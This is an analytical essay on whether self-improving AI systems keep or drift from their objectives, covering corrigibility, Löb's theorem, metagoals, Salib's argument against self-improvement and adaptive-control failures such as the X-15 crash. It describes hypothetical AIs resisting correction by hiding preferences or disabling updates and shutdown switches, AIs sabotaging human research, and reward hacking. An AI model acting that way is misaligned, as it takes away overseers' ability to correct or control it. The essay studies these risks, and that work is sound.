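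These guarantees assume the errors are small in every situation, including ones nobody thought of. The paperclip example suggests why this assumption may be unrealistic, since "make paperclips" is a reasonable objective in an office but would be terrible for an agent that can take apart planets.

The exponential result is the nearest thing in this literature to a proof of step 3, but it shows only that a nearly rational agent could ruin itself if nothing outside corrected it. It is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that it doesn't imply every such agent will do this badly. The limit on mistakes also applies only to the agent's first version. If every later version stayed within ε of the best it could do in its situation, the loss would never exceed ε. They also leave out any mechanism that lets people correct the agent, and suggest that including one might give more optimistic results.

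### Learning can change what an objective means

In these models, the utility function is a separate component that changes only if the agent changes it. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues doubt that minds built more like ours would have such a component. They argue that learning can change what an agent pursues without the agent deciding to change it.

An agent's objective can change through "motivation drift." In people, things that predict a reward become rewarding in themselves. Money is an example, and the same process may explain how people come to love stamp collecting. A machine that learned this way could pick up new final objectives throughout its life. The obvious remedy is to hard-code its objective and have it work out, every time, whether an action serves that objective.

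But hard-coding makes a different problem worse. As an agent learns, it changes the concepts used to define its objective, which Herd and colleagues call representation drift. For example, someone who decides that cows are pets will start protecting cows, even though their attitude to pets hasn't changed. Similarly, an AI told to make people happy might start with conventional methods and later conclude that forcibly giving them heroin works better.

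Motivation drift gives people some protection when the meaning of an objective shifts. A Christian who loses their faith may go on helping the poor because they now value doing so for its own sake. A machine with one hard-coded objective would have no such independent values to limit the effect of the shift.

Herd and colleagues also consider an agent that deliberately tampers with its motivation system so that it is easily satisfied, as the hedonistic chess player did. Or an agent might deceive itself. For example, one that values fluffy bunnies could simulate them instead of looking after real ones. They accept that a realistic agent would in theory refuse to edit its motivations, but they worry about how much computation it needs, since it has to predict the state of the world that each action would lead to and then judge that state by its present objective. People seem to do this for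 only some of their decisions and otherwise rely on a learned sense of what tends to work out well, which takes less computation. An AI that did the full calculation for every thought might be too slow to compete. They suggest a compromise in which the AI uses the learned sense to select its thoughts and the full calculation to select its actions.

I think value drift through experience is a stronger challenge to goal preservation than the mathematics of small mistakes, because the agent never gets the chance to refuse it. Gandhi can turn down a pill, but he would find it much harder to turn down forty years of experience, especially if he can't know in advance which of his values it will change. The paper offers no measurements, however, so it does not show how fast or how far a machine's values would drift.

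The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig went further in 2020 and argued that a sufficiently general AI could revise its final goal for good reasons. Like Herd and colleagues, he begins with what the goal means. An AI set on turning the world into paperclips would have to decide whether something shaped like a paperclip still counts as one when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. If it decided not, it might stop. According to Totschnig, technical definitions don't solve the problem because they rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. For example, instructions from centuries ago might mention phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things. Someone who had to carry them out today could declare the task impossible or try to work out what the writers would have wanted had they known modern chemistry.

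His other argument is that a general intelligence would understand that a goal's validity depends on values, so it would ask whether the goal it had been given was worth pursuing. If no value it recognised supported the goal, it would adopt another. On this view, people who reorient their lives have sometimes learned something, though defenders of goal preservation tend to attribute such changes to a flaw in their programming.

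The argument from meaning seems right to me, but I am less sure about the one from validity. An agent could understand that nothing justifies its objective and keep pursuing it, just as an egoist may know every argument for altruism and still not want to become an altruist. Totschnig's validity argument works only if the agent cares whether its goals are justified, which presumably depends on how people built it. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people are sometimes argued out of goals that had seemed final. Some take this as a reason to expect that AIs will come to want what humans want. But even if an AI could change its mind, we couldn't infer from that what it would want instead. Totschnig himself thinks his argument should calm fears of a paperclip AI but also end hopes of controlling a superhuman one.

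*Will AI be able to rethink its goals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that today's language models can already weigh goals against one another. Its example is a system that writes personalised advertisements and has to check that they are legally honest. This deliberation is useful only if it can stop the system from pursuing its main goal. But a system that refuses to write a dishonest advertisement may just be following an objective that ranks above the task, so its refusal isn't yet evidence that it can revise a final objective.

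### Would giving up a goal be irrational?

Some philosophers reject Omohundro's reasoning even for an agent that has a clear goal and doesn't learn. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* defines the term as adopting suitable means to one's ends. The paper argues that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the required means to a goal it still has.

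A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gave a good test case. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button, but she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires. On the second day she no longer cares about the wall, so leaving it half-finished doesn't conflict with any goal she still has. At what point was she irrational?

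The critic answers that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and could see that she wouldn't get one unless she kept that goal. Southan and colleagues reply that means-rationality allows someone to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when they fail.

The critic's argument seems stronger to me, at least for AI. An agent that ranks possible futures by what it wants now will prefer a blue wall to a half-painted one, so it will press the button. Another commenter distinguished between maximising future value by today's standard and maximising it by whatever standard the agent has at each later time. An agent of the second type would gladly switch to very easy goals, like the hedonistic agent. Southan rejects that comparison because he doesn't claim that agents would gain anything by abandoning their goals, or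 that they *will* abandon them. He also grants that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. His remaining point is a narrow one about what rationality requires, and it gives us little reason to expect an agent's goals to drift.

Other critics dispute instrumental convergence as a whole. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues that nobody can predict bad outcomes from the range of possible plans without also taking a view on how an AI will tend to choose among them. *Against Instrumental Convergence* questions the premise that agents must have goals, on the grounds that most possible minds don't maximise utility in the usual sense.

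A defender of goal preservation could correctly reply that any behaviour maximises *some* utility function. Everitt and colleagues construct one by defining a function that returns 1 when the agent's latest action fits its pattern of behaviour. But an objective in this sense predicts nothing, since an agent that wandered aimlessly would be maximising a function that rewards aimless wandering. Goal preservation is only a meaningful claim if the agent represents some outcome and chooses actions to bring it about. I find this objection fairly persuasive as a warning against treating goal preservation as a law that covers every AI.

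### The price of a steady objective

Where goal preservation holds, the conclusion in step 3 doesn't follow. A system that has complete control over its objective and improves itself indefinitely can keep the same objective because it has those abilities. In the earlier drift arithmetic, the agent itself would supply the correction that keeps *r* below 1. But it would correct towards its present objective, including any mistake its makers put there.

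Suppose the chess robot's makers want it to spend half its time on checkers. By the earlier numbers, chess is worth 6 to the robot now and would be worth 3 after the change. A realistic agent would give up anything worth less than 3 to it to prevent the change, whether by arguing, hiding its preferences or disabling the update. It needn't dislike its makers or care about its own survival to do this.

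The missing property is usually called *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues set it out as a research problem in 2015. Everitt and colleagues list its absence among the unsolved problems with their realistic agent, which would resist even well-founded corrections to its utility function. They describe a related problem with value learning, in which the designers intend the utility function to improve as the system learns what people want. A realistic agent would prefer to stop learning, because it would judge any revision to be a mistake by its present utility function.

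The exceptions to goal preservation give people some leverage. If the robot expects its makers to switch it off unless it accepts checkers, accepting is worth 3 and refusing is worth 0, so it should accept. But disabling the switch would be worth 6, so the threat works only while the robot can't disable it.

It would be better to build an agent that has no incentive to resist correction. A commenter in the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* says people have tried to describe such an agent mathematically but haven't yet found a satisfying way to do it. Tětek and colleagues also considered the problem far from solved in 2020. Researchers have reported language models protecting their values in experiments, so the problem isn't only theoretical.

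This creates a tension between steps 3 and 4 of the claim. The better an agent guards its objective, the less we should expect it to drift and the more we should expect it to resist correction. An agent indifferent to its objective might drift a long way, but it would have no motive to stop people from restoring its original objective.

Both steps can still be true if an agent resists deliberate changes but drifts in ways it doesn't notice. The agents that Herd and colleagues describe might do this, and so do many people. Someone's values may change considerably over thirty years without their regretting it, even though at the start they would have refused a pill that made the same change overnight.

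## Can a system check that its improved successor will keep its objective?

An agent can try to keep its objective and still lose it by building a successor that pursues a different one. The realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues never makes this mistake, but a real system would have to check its successor's objective. The successors that matter most are the hardest to check, because a successor worth building will probably do things its builder could not have predicted.

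### Rewriting only after a proof

A mathematical proof is the strictest check available, and the Gödel machine changes its code only when it has one. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts that run side by side. One part interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over its remaining lifetime.

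The proof searcher goes through possible rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a certain rewrite now would bring higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching, so the value of waiting already includes any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and initial searcher. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. It would therefore protect its objective much as the realistic agent does, while starting with plenty of room to improve. In theory, this comes close to the stable design that would refute the claim.

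The limits are severe, though. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore has to pass over some changes that would help, and with limited time it also misses those whose proofs are too long. Schmidhuber isn't much troubled by this, because he thinks humans can't do much either where no proof exists. That seems hasty, since engineers improve programs every day without proving that their changes help, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used tests instead of proofs.

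The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true. A false axiom about the environment could lead to a valid proof that a harmful rewrite is a good idea. Even with true axioms, the machine might stop improving itself. Schmidhuber describes a task in which it earns the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever, as quickly as possible. It might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, while keeping its objective.

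A Gödel machine that finds no proof simply stays as it is. If proofs are scarce, the likely result is stagnation rather than drift.

### Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

Proofs become much harder to find when the successor will make its own decisions. The builder can't work through all those decisions in advance (if it could, it would hardly need the successor), so it needs a general reason to trust whatever the successor decides. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), treat this as the problem of making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable, even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is.

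An obvious general reason would be that the successor acts only on proofs, and that proofs are trustworthy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that this reasoning breaks down when the successor uses the same proof system as its builder. They were looking for "tiling" agents, which would approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, and so on down the line, like a repeating pattern of tiles. What gets in the way is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Call the proof system T. Löb's theorem states:

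If T proves the sentence "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

If T is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence in quotation marks for every P, even though a good proof system should prove only true things. Let P be "2 + 2 = 5". T already proves that 2 + 2 is not 5. If it also proved that sentence for this P, it could prove that T never proves 2 + 2 = 5, and hence that T contains no contradiction. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

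The general case works the same way. Suppose T proves the sentence for some P, and add "P is false" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove P, which means that the extra axiom causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T alone can prove P.

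Suppose a builder and its successor both reason in T, and the successor takes an action only when T proves it safe, meaning that the action serves the builder's objective.

1. The builder reads the successor's code and proves that if the successor takes action *b*, then T proves *b* is safe.
2. It would like to conclude that *b* is safe.
3. For that, it needs the sentence "if T proves *b* is safe, then *b* is safe".
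4. The builder can rely only on what T proves, so T has to prove this sentence.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T can already prove that *b* is safe, with no appeal to the successor's judgement.

The builder is back to examining every action the successor might take.

The builder could avoid this problem by giving its successor a formal system T and itself using a stronger one, T plus an axiom that T is trustworthy. But the successor could then approve only a successor with a still weaker system. A builder with ten such axioms would run out after ten generations, each able to prove less than its parent. Too much trust also causes problems. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that an agent with complete faith in its successors might put off pressing a vital button because it was sure a later version would press it, and every later version might reason the same way.

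The obstacle also matters for the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber writes that a proof that one rewrite is good also covers all the later rewrites it affects. That may be true of any such proof the machine finds, but Löb's theorem suggests that these proofs will be hard to find. Schmidhuber notes that the machine only has to prove which option is better, not calculate exact utilities, and that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth a negligible downside. Even then, the machine seems to need to assume that finding proofs sooner is good, which is close to the trust it cannot justify.

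The successor may still be safe even if the builder cannot prove it.

### Trusting without certainty

People hire colleagues smarter than themselves without proof that they can be trusted. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would tile, meaning that they would choose successors that keep their objective. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport tried to show this. They say that one version of an agent trusts another if the first, given the chance to modify the second, would not prefer to do so. Their agents use updateless decision theory, so they act in the way they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face.

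The easiest case is an agent that chooses its whole policy in one calculation. If the agent's success depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks, any plan that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. The agent therefore never has a positive reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that decides everything at once leaves no decisions to a later self that it would need to trust.

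An agent that decides one step at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and somebody erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red too, and may end up with $5. Such an agent would have good reason to modify itself, so a theorem about self-trust has to assume that these situations don't arise.

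The best theorem in the paper covers an agent that knows the rule by which it will choose later but not what it will choose. Under certain assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that a self-modification can change only one response to one situation and cannot force further self-modifications, which excludes most of what people mean by recursive self-improvement. Another is that the agent must value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

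They call these results mathematical sketches, and they have no such theorem for agents with limited computing power, the only kind anyone can build. Logical induction, a promising framework for these agents, describes how they can hold sensible beliefs about mathematical facts they haven't had time to work out. But an agent's early beliefs may be almost anything, so a commitment based on them could be arbitrary.

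They also expect any realistic theorem about agents that learn to include some restriction. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences. Testing has the same problem. A builder can run its successor for a month before handing over control, but good behavior during that month may be weak evidence of what the successor will do with more power.

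### How small errors add up

Suppose each system builds its successor once it is 99% confident that the successor will keep its objective, which leaves a 1% chance of corrupting the objective in each generation. If nothing ever repairs the corruption, the chance that the objective is still intact after *n* generations is 0.99*ⁿ*, which is about 50% after 69 generations and 37% after 100.

Now suppose that a corrupted objective has a 10% chance of repair in each generation. If *p* is the chance that the objective is intact, then

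*p* in the next generation = 0.99 × *p* + 0.10 × (1 − *p*).

The decline stops at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, where losses and repairs balance, even though the error rate is the same as before.

The error rate might also change over time. If the chance of corruption is 1% divided by the square of the generation number, it falls from 1% to 0.25% to 0.11% and so on. These risks add up to about 1.6%, so roughly 98% of such lines stay intact forever without repair.

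| Chance of corruption per generation | Chance of repair | Intact after 100 generations | Intact in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 37% | 0% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 1% ÷ generation number | none | 95% | 0%, but extremely slowly |
| 1% ÷ square of generation number | none | 98% | 98% |
| 1%, growing by 5% each generation | none | 0% | 0% |

The rates in the table are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for a self-improving agent. The starting rate of 1% does little to determine how long the objective survives. If the error rate is 1% divided by the generation number, every line of successors is certain to be corrupted eventually, but 87% of lines would still be intact after a million generations.

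It is hard to say whether errors would shrink. More capable builders might be better at checking, but their successors would also be more complicated. If the added complexity outweighs the better checking and the risk grows by 5% a generation, about 12% of lines keep their objective through the first 50 generations.

Even if repair keeps the objective intact 91% of the time, a line of successors would typically spend about 90 of 1,000 generations with a corrupted objective, in spells averaging ten generations. That could be acceptable if the damage were reversible. If a single corrupted generation could do permanent harm, the line would need to avoid corruption entirely, and the chance of that over 100 generations is 37%. A corrupted agent might also resist repair to protect its new objective. If resistance cut the chance of repair from 10% to 0.1%, the share of generations with an intact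 objective would fall towards 9%.

### Limiting the pace of change

Errors might be made to shrink by design. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving a system a "metagoal", a goal about how its other goals may change. The simplest version requires each change in the system's top-level goals to be smaller than the one before. If *d* measures how different two sets of goals are, and *c* is a number below 1, then

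*d*(next goals, present goals) < *c* × *d*(present goals, previous goals).

If the first change has size 1 and *c* = 0.9, the changes can never add up to more than 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, however many times the system changes its goals.

Goertzel doesn't expect a real system to follow the rule exactly. He predicts that chance events would keep its goals fluctuating slightly, like a damped spring that keeps receiving random kicks. He also proposes metagoals for "moderated goal evolution", which let goals keep developing, but only at a modest pace. In more flexible versions, the metagoal and even the measure of distance can change too, as long as they change gradually.

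Goertzel prefers metagoals to unchangeable code, guardrails or a second AI guarding the first. He thinks the adaptable parts of an advanced system will often find ways around the fixed parts, and that the system could bribe or persuade somebody to change the fixed parts. But he also lists ways metagoals could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or its self-modifications might gradually weaken the metagoal's influence. The measure of how far the goals have moved might miss something important, so the goals could drift while appearing steady. He calls his mathematics semi-formal and thinks the general problem has no complete solution.

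The steady fluctuation could also let a system's goals drift far from the original ones, because the rule compares them only with the previous goals. Once the changes stop shrinking, a hundred changes of 0.01 in the same direction add up to a change of 1, and the rule does nothing to reverse them. Goertzel argues that the system would be drawn towards a single stable pattern from any starting point, which would prevent unlimited drift. But then its final goals would not depend on the goals its makers gave it, which were presumably the ones they wanted to preserve.

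### When the objective no longer refers to anything

Every method so far assumes that one can say whether the successor has the same objective as its builder. Peter de Blanc described cases in 2011 where this question has no clear answer. An agent may define its objective in terms of things in its model of the world, then adopt a better model that doesn't contain them. He called this an *ontological crisis*. It is the phlogiston problem that Totschnig raised, applied to the agent's own utility function. The builder and successor may have identical code for the function, so comparing their code would reveal no problem, but the successor no longer has the inputs the function needs.

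De Blanc suggested translating the new model into the old one. The agent looks for the mapping between them that best preserves how actions lead from one state to another, then uses it to assign utilities to the new states. Suppose an agent's old model had two states, a warm room with utility 1 and a cold room with utility 0, and its new model has three. A new state that behaves exactly like the warm room gets 1, one that behaves exactly like the cold room gets 0, and one that best matches a 70:30 mixture of warm and cold gets 0.7.

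This translation gives the agent something to aim at, but it may lose what the agent's makers cared about. For example, the old model might not distinguish a happy person from a convincing film of one. A new model that does distinguish them may still map both to the same old state, if both respond to the agent's actions in the same way. The agent would then have no reason to prefer the person to the film. Its makers never had to specify which they meant, because they could not express the difference in the old model.

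The Gödel machine mostly avoids an ontological crisis because it defines its utility over a reward signal, a number in memory that stays well defined under almost any change in the system's model of physics. However, this makes it vulnerable to reward hacking.

### Declining to improve

An agent that can't solve these problems might decide not to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (May 2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that a more capable successor would threaten the AI that made it, for the same reasons that advanced AI threatens people.

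Copying its own objective into the successor doesn't necessarily help. If the objective rewards an AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same objective will compete with it for steel. A shared objective that counts paperclips regardless of which AI makes them avoids this, but training can still give an AI a different goal from the one being rewarded. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests in a setting where keys were always scarce. When they moved the agent to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value that. The successor would then be better at the original objective but disastrous by the first AI's values.

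The outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognizing this risk, improving itself, and giving a successor the goals it wants. Salib thinks the first is the easiest and the last is the hardest, since most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Several such AIs might cooperate to sabotage human research. If he is right, a system that recognizes the danger but cannot check its successor will stop improving itself, and uncontrolled drift would come mainly from systems that do not recognize the danger.

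The argument is weakest for modest improvements. An AI could get faster processors, better tools or more accurate knowledge without retraining the part of itself that holds its goals. It could also make changes in small steps, keep backups and delete temporary copies once they finish a task. Salib accepts that faster hardware carries less risk, though he suspects a mind running at enormous speed would develop new priorities. Still, a series of fairly safe improvements might take an AI well beyond human level, and perhaps make it better at checking riskier changes.

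An AI might find it easier to verify that a successor shares a simple, explicit objective than one as complicated as human values. In that case, the deterrent would be stronger for AIs with human values, which are the systems people should worry about least.

Some cautious AIs would still build a successor without being sure it would keep their goals. Suppose an AI expects an 80% chance that its makers will soon replace it with a model that doesn't share its goals. If it stays as it is, those goals have a 20% chance of surviving, so a successor with even a 50% chance of keeping them would be a better bet. If Anyone Builds It predicts that AIs won't hold back, and suggests that they may eventually understand their own weights or design an AI that is easier to understand. They would then fix whatever *they* regard as flaws, which might include any humane goals their engineers had managed to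 instil.

Salib acknowledges that even if every AI declined to improve itself, humans could still push AI past human level, and might do so using systems that are unaware of their own goals.

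## What does control theory say about systems that adjust themselves while running?

Engineers have built machines that adjust themselves while running since the 1950s. Their field, adaptive control, began with autopilots. In a lecture on its history, Hovakimyan, an engineer at the University of Illinois, recounts that aircraft of the early 1950s flew at such a range of heights and speeds that no single fixed setting worked across the whole range.

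The setting that matters most is usually a *gain*, which determines how strongly a controller corrects an error of a given size. An aircraft wanders off course if the gain is too low, and oscillates if it is so high that each correction overshoots. An adaptive controller uses new data to change its own gain in flight, which is self-modification on a small scale. The controller can't change its objective, so it tests only part of the claim, namely whether a machine that keeps changing itself in response to new data must become unstable.

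### A quantity that cannot grow

The standard tool for answering this comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov (1857–1918). A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction and never gains any, so we know it can't climb out without having to calculate its path. Lyapunov's method is to look for a quantity that behaves like the marble's energy, which engineers call a Lyapunov function. It must be zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increase as the system runs.

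Suppose *x* is the angle between where an aircraft's nose points and where it should point, and write *x*′ for its rate of change. Engineers call the aircraft the *plant*. It obeys

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*, with control *u* = −*kx*.

Without control, and with *a* = 1, any error grows about 2.7 times larger every second. With control, *x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x*, so the error shrinks as long as the gain *k* is larger than *a*. The designer doesn't know *a*, and therefore lets the gain rise for as long as there is any error:

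*k*′ = *gx*²

where *g* is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. To prove that this works, pick any fixed gain *k*\* larger than *a* and define

*V* = *x*²/2 + (*k* − *k*\*)²/(2*g*).

Its rate of change is

*V*′ = *x* × *x*′ + (*k* − *k*\*) × *k*′/*g* = (*a* − *k*)*x*² + (*k* − *k*\*)*x*² = −(*k*\* − *a*)*x*².

This is never positive, so *V* can't grow, and *x* and *k* both stay bounded. Since the gain is bounded and never falls, it must level off, which can happen only if the error goes to zero. The controller doesn't need the value of *k*\*, which appears only in the proof.

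With *a* = 1, *g* = 1, an initial error of 1 and an initial gain of 0, the error first rises to 1.41 because the gain is too low. It starts to fall when the gain passes 1, and approaches zero as the gain settles at about 2.41. So a machine can change the gain that governs its behaviour, using live data and without human approval, and still be provably stable.

A weakness of the proof, however, is that *V*′ contains *x* but not *k*, so nothing pulls the gain towards any particular value. The gain stops changing when the error reaches zero, whatever its value is at that point.

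### From a proof to an oscillation

A constant disturbance *d*, such as a steady crosswind, changes the equation to *x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x* + *d*. The error then settles near *d*/(*k* − *a*) instead of vanishing, so *x*² stays positive and the gain keeps rising. Random noise, such as gusts from the left and right, has the same effect because the squared errors it causes are positive and can't cancel out. In the proof, the disturbance adds a term *dx* to *V*′, which outweighs the negative term when the error is small.

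With *d* = 1 and a starting gain of 2, the gain passes 10 after about four minutes and 16 after about twenty minutes. The growing gain does no harm in these equations, and the error falls from 1 to less than 0.07.

Real machinery takes time to respond, though. Suppose the command to the tail passes through two parts in a row, each with a lag of 0.1 seconds, meaning that it closes about 63% of the gap to its command in that time. Motions of the aircraft then grow or fade as *e*^(λ*t*), where λ solves

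(λ − 1)(1 + 0.1λ)² + *k* = 0, or 0.01λ³ + 0.19λ² + 0.8λ + (*k* − 1) = 0.

Under the nineteenth-century Routh–Hurwitz criterion, all such motions fade if every coefficient is positive and the product of the middle two exceeds the product of the outer two. The first condition requires *k* > 1. The second requires 0.19 × 0.8 > 0.01 × (*k* − 1), which gives *k* < 16.2.

So the aircraft is stable only for gains between 1 and 16.2, and the drifting gain leaves that range after about twenty minutes. The nose then begins to swing back and forth every 0.7 seconds. The swings make *x*² larger, so the update rule raises the gain faster, which makes the swings worse. The rule is based on the assumption that more gain always corrects an error, which is false above 16.2.

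Anyone who judged the controller by its error would have seen it improve for twenty minutes.

In the early 1980s, four engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that published adaptive controllers had this kind of fault. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) used analysis and simulation to examine how a wide class of these controllers handled output disturbances and "unmodelled dynamics", which are behaviours of the plant that the designer's equations leave out, like the lags above. A fuller report, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983), traced the fault to two parts of the feedback loop with infinite gain, where a limited input can produce an unlimited output. A command that oscillated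 at the wrong frequency, or a persistent disturbance, could drive up the controller's gain until it excited the unmodelled dynamics.

When a journal published the counterexamples by Rohrs and colleagues in 1985, an editor acknowledged in a note that the work had "spurred much discussion" for years, and the journal added a commentary by the Swedish control theorist Karl Åström. The earlier stability proofs remained valid for plants that matched their assumptions, but the counterexamples showed that even a small mismatch could be enough to make the proofs useless.

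### The X-15

The most famous failure of an adaptive controller, on the X-15 rocket plane, happened before most of this theory existed. A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at 45,000 feet, and it could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air to steer with. Only the third of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. That aircraft flew 65 times between December 1961 and November 1967.

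NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the aircraft's controller adjusted itself in flight. A simple, fixed model calculated how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's command, with time constants of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller compared this with the aircraft's actual motion and corrected the difference. The gain changer kept raising the gain, or the strength of the correction, until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability. It lowered the gain when the oscillation exceeded a preset level. The engineers therefore didn't have to know the aircraft's aerodynamics precisely in advance.

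This mostly worked well. On re-entry, where flight conditions changed fastest, the adaptive controller damped oscillations sooner than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two aircraft. One pilot wrote that it left him time for checking instruments and "sightseeing". It also compensated for broken components so well that pilots generally didn't notice them. Maintenance technicians found eight electronic failures that had not affected performance in flight. Such compensation improves reliability, but it can also hide faults in a self-adjusting system.

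The gain changer relied on the small oscillation, which it couldn't always detect. The mechanical linkages had some play, so the loop wasn't closed until a movement was large enough to take up the slack. When movements were small, the gain drifted above its critical value, and the pilot's controls shook briefly at the next larger movement. The engineers reduced the problem by slowing the actuators and making the gain drop faster. More serious incidents occurred on two flights, when large commands saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation. The gain went up when it should have come down, and the pilot briefly lost control in roll.

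On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took the aircraft up for the last time. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight almost second by second:

- About a minute after release, the motor of an experiment in the wingtip began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Two malfunction lights came on.
- Adams carried out a planned manoeuvre of rocking the wings, went past the specified angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right.
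- Ground control told him several times that he was on course and looking good.
- Just under four minutes after release, he reported a spin. He came out of it after three turns, upside down in a 45-degree dive.
- Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at full speed.
- The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

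Barshi and his co-authors conclude that loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. But they trace the start of the accident to the arcing experiment, which management had not required anyone to test for flight conditions. The instrument that showed the aircraft's attitude had two modes, and Adams probably read it in the wrong one. He also seems to have forgotten to switch off the MH-96 when he changed to manual control. Switching it off would probably have prevented the limit cycle. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

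Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the original accident board recommended a heading display for the control room and vertigo screening for pilots. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. A later NASA review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), called it the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. One case with this many causes is weak evidence about adaptive control in general, but it does show that the danger Honeywell's engineers had designed around could return at a critical moment, and that the tendency to oscillate at high gain was already known.

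Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, examined whether an adaptive controller designed by Lyapunov's method could have saved the aircraft. In an earlier version of this work, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, they simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, representing the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path near the top of its climb, went into a spin and developed a limit cycle. With the modern controller, it completed the flight. They wrote that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

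This last conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. The 80% loss was an assumption about what the disturbance could have caused, made without the recorded flight data. The model also didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, and it didn't include a pilot misreading a display. But the comparison is informative because both controllers adapt. The later one accounts for the limits of its actuators and doesn't change its settings in response to errors caused by those limits.

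### Quiet spells and sudden bursts

In the worked example, a disturbance makes the gain drift. A controller that estimates the properties of its plant (the system it controls) can also drift because its data vary too little to determine those properties.

Suppose the control has an unknown strength *b*, so that *x*′ = *ax* + *bu*, and that the true values are *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The controller estimates both and uses the estimates to hold *x* at 1. In steady conditions it keeps measuring *x* = 1, *u* = −1 and *x*′ = 0, which implies only that *a* = *b*. Estimates of (5, 5) or (0.05, 0.05) fit these data as well as (1, 1), so noise can move the estimates along the line *a* = *b* without causing any error that would reveal the change.

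The estimates matter as soon as something disturbs *x*. Say the controller is designed to close the gap to 1 at a rate equal to the size of the gap. It then uses a gain of (1 + *a*)/*b*, which is 2 for the correct estimates but 21 for (0.05, 0.05). With the two lags from before, 21 is far into the unstable range, so *x* starts to swing. The swings finally provide varied data, which brings the estimates back to sensible values. The swings then die out, and the drift can start again.

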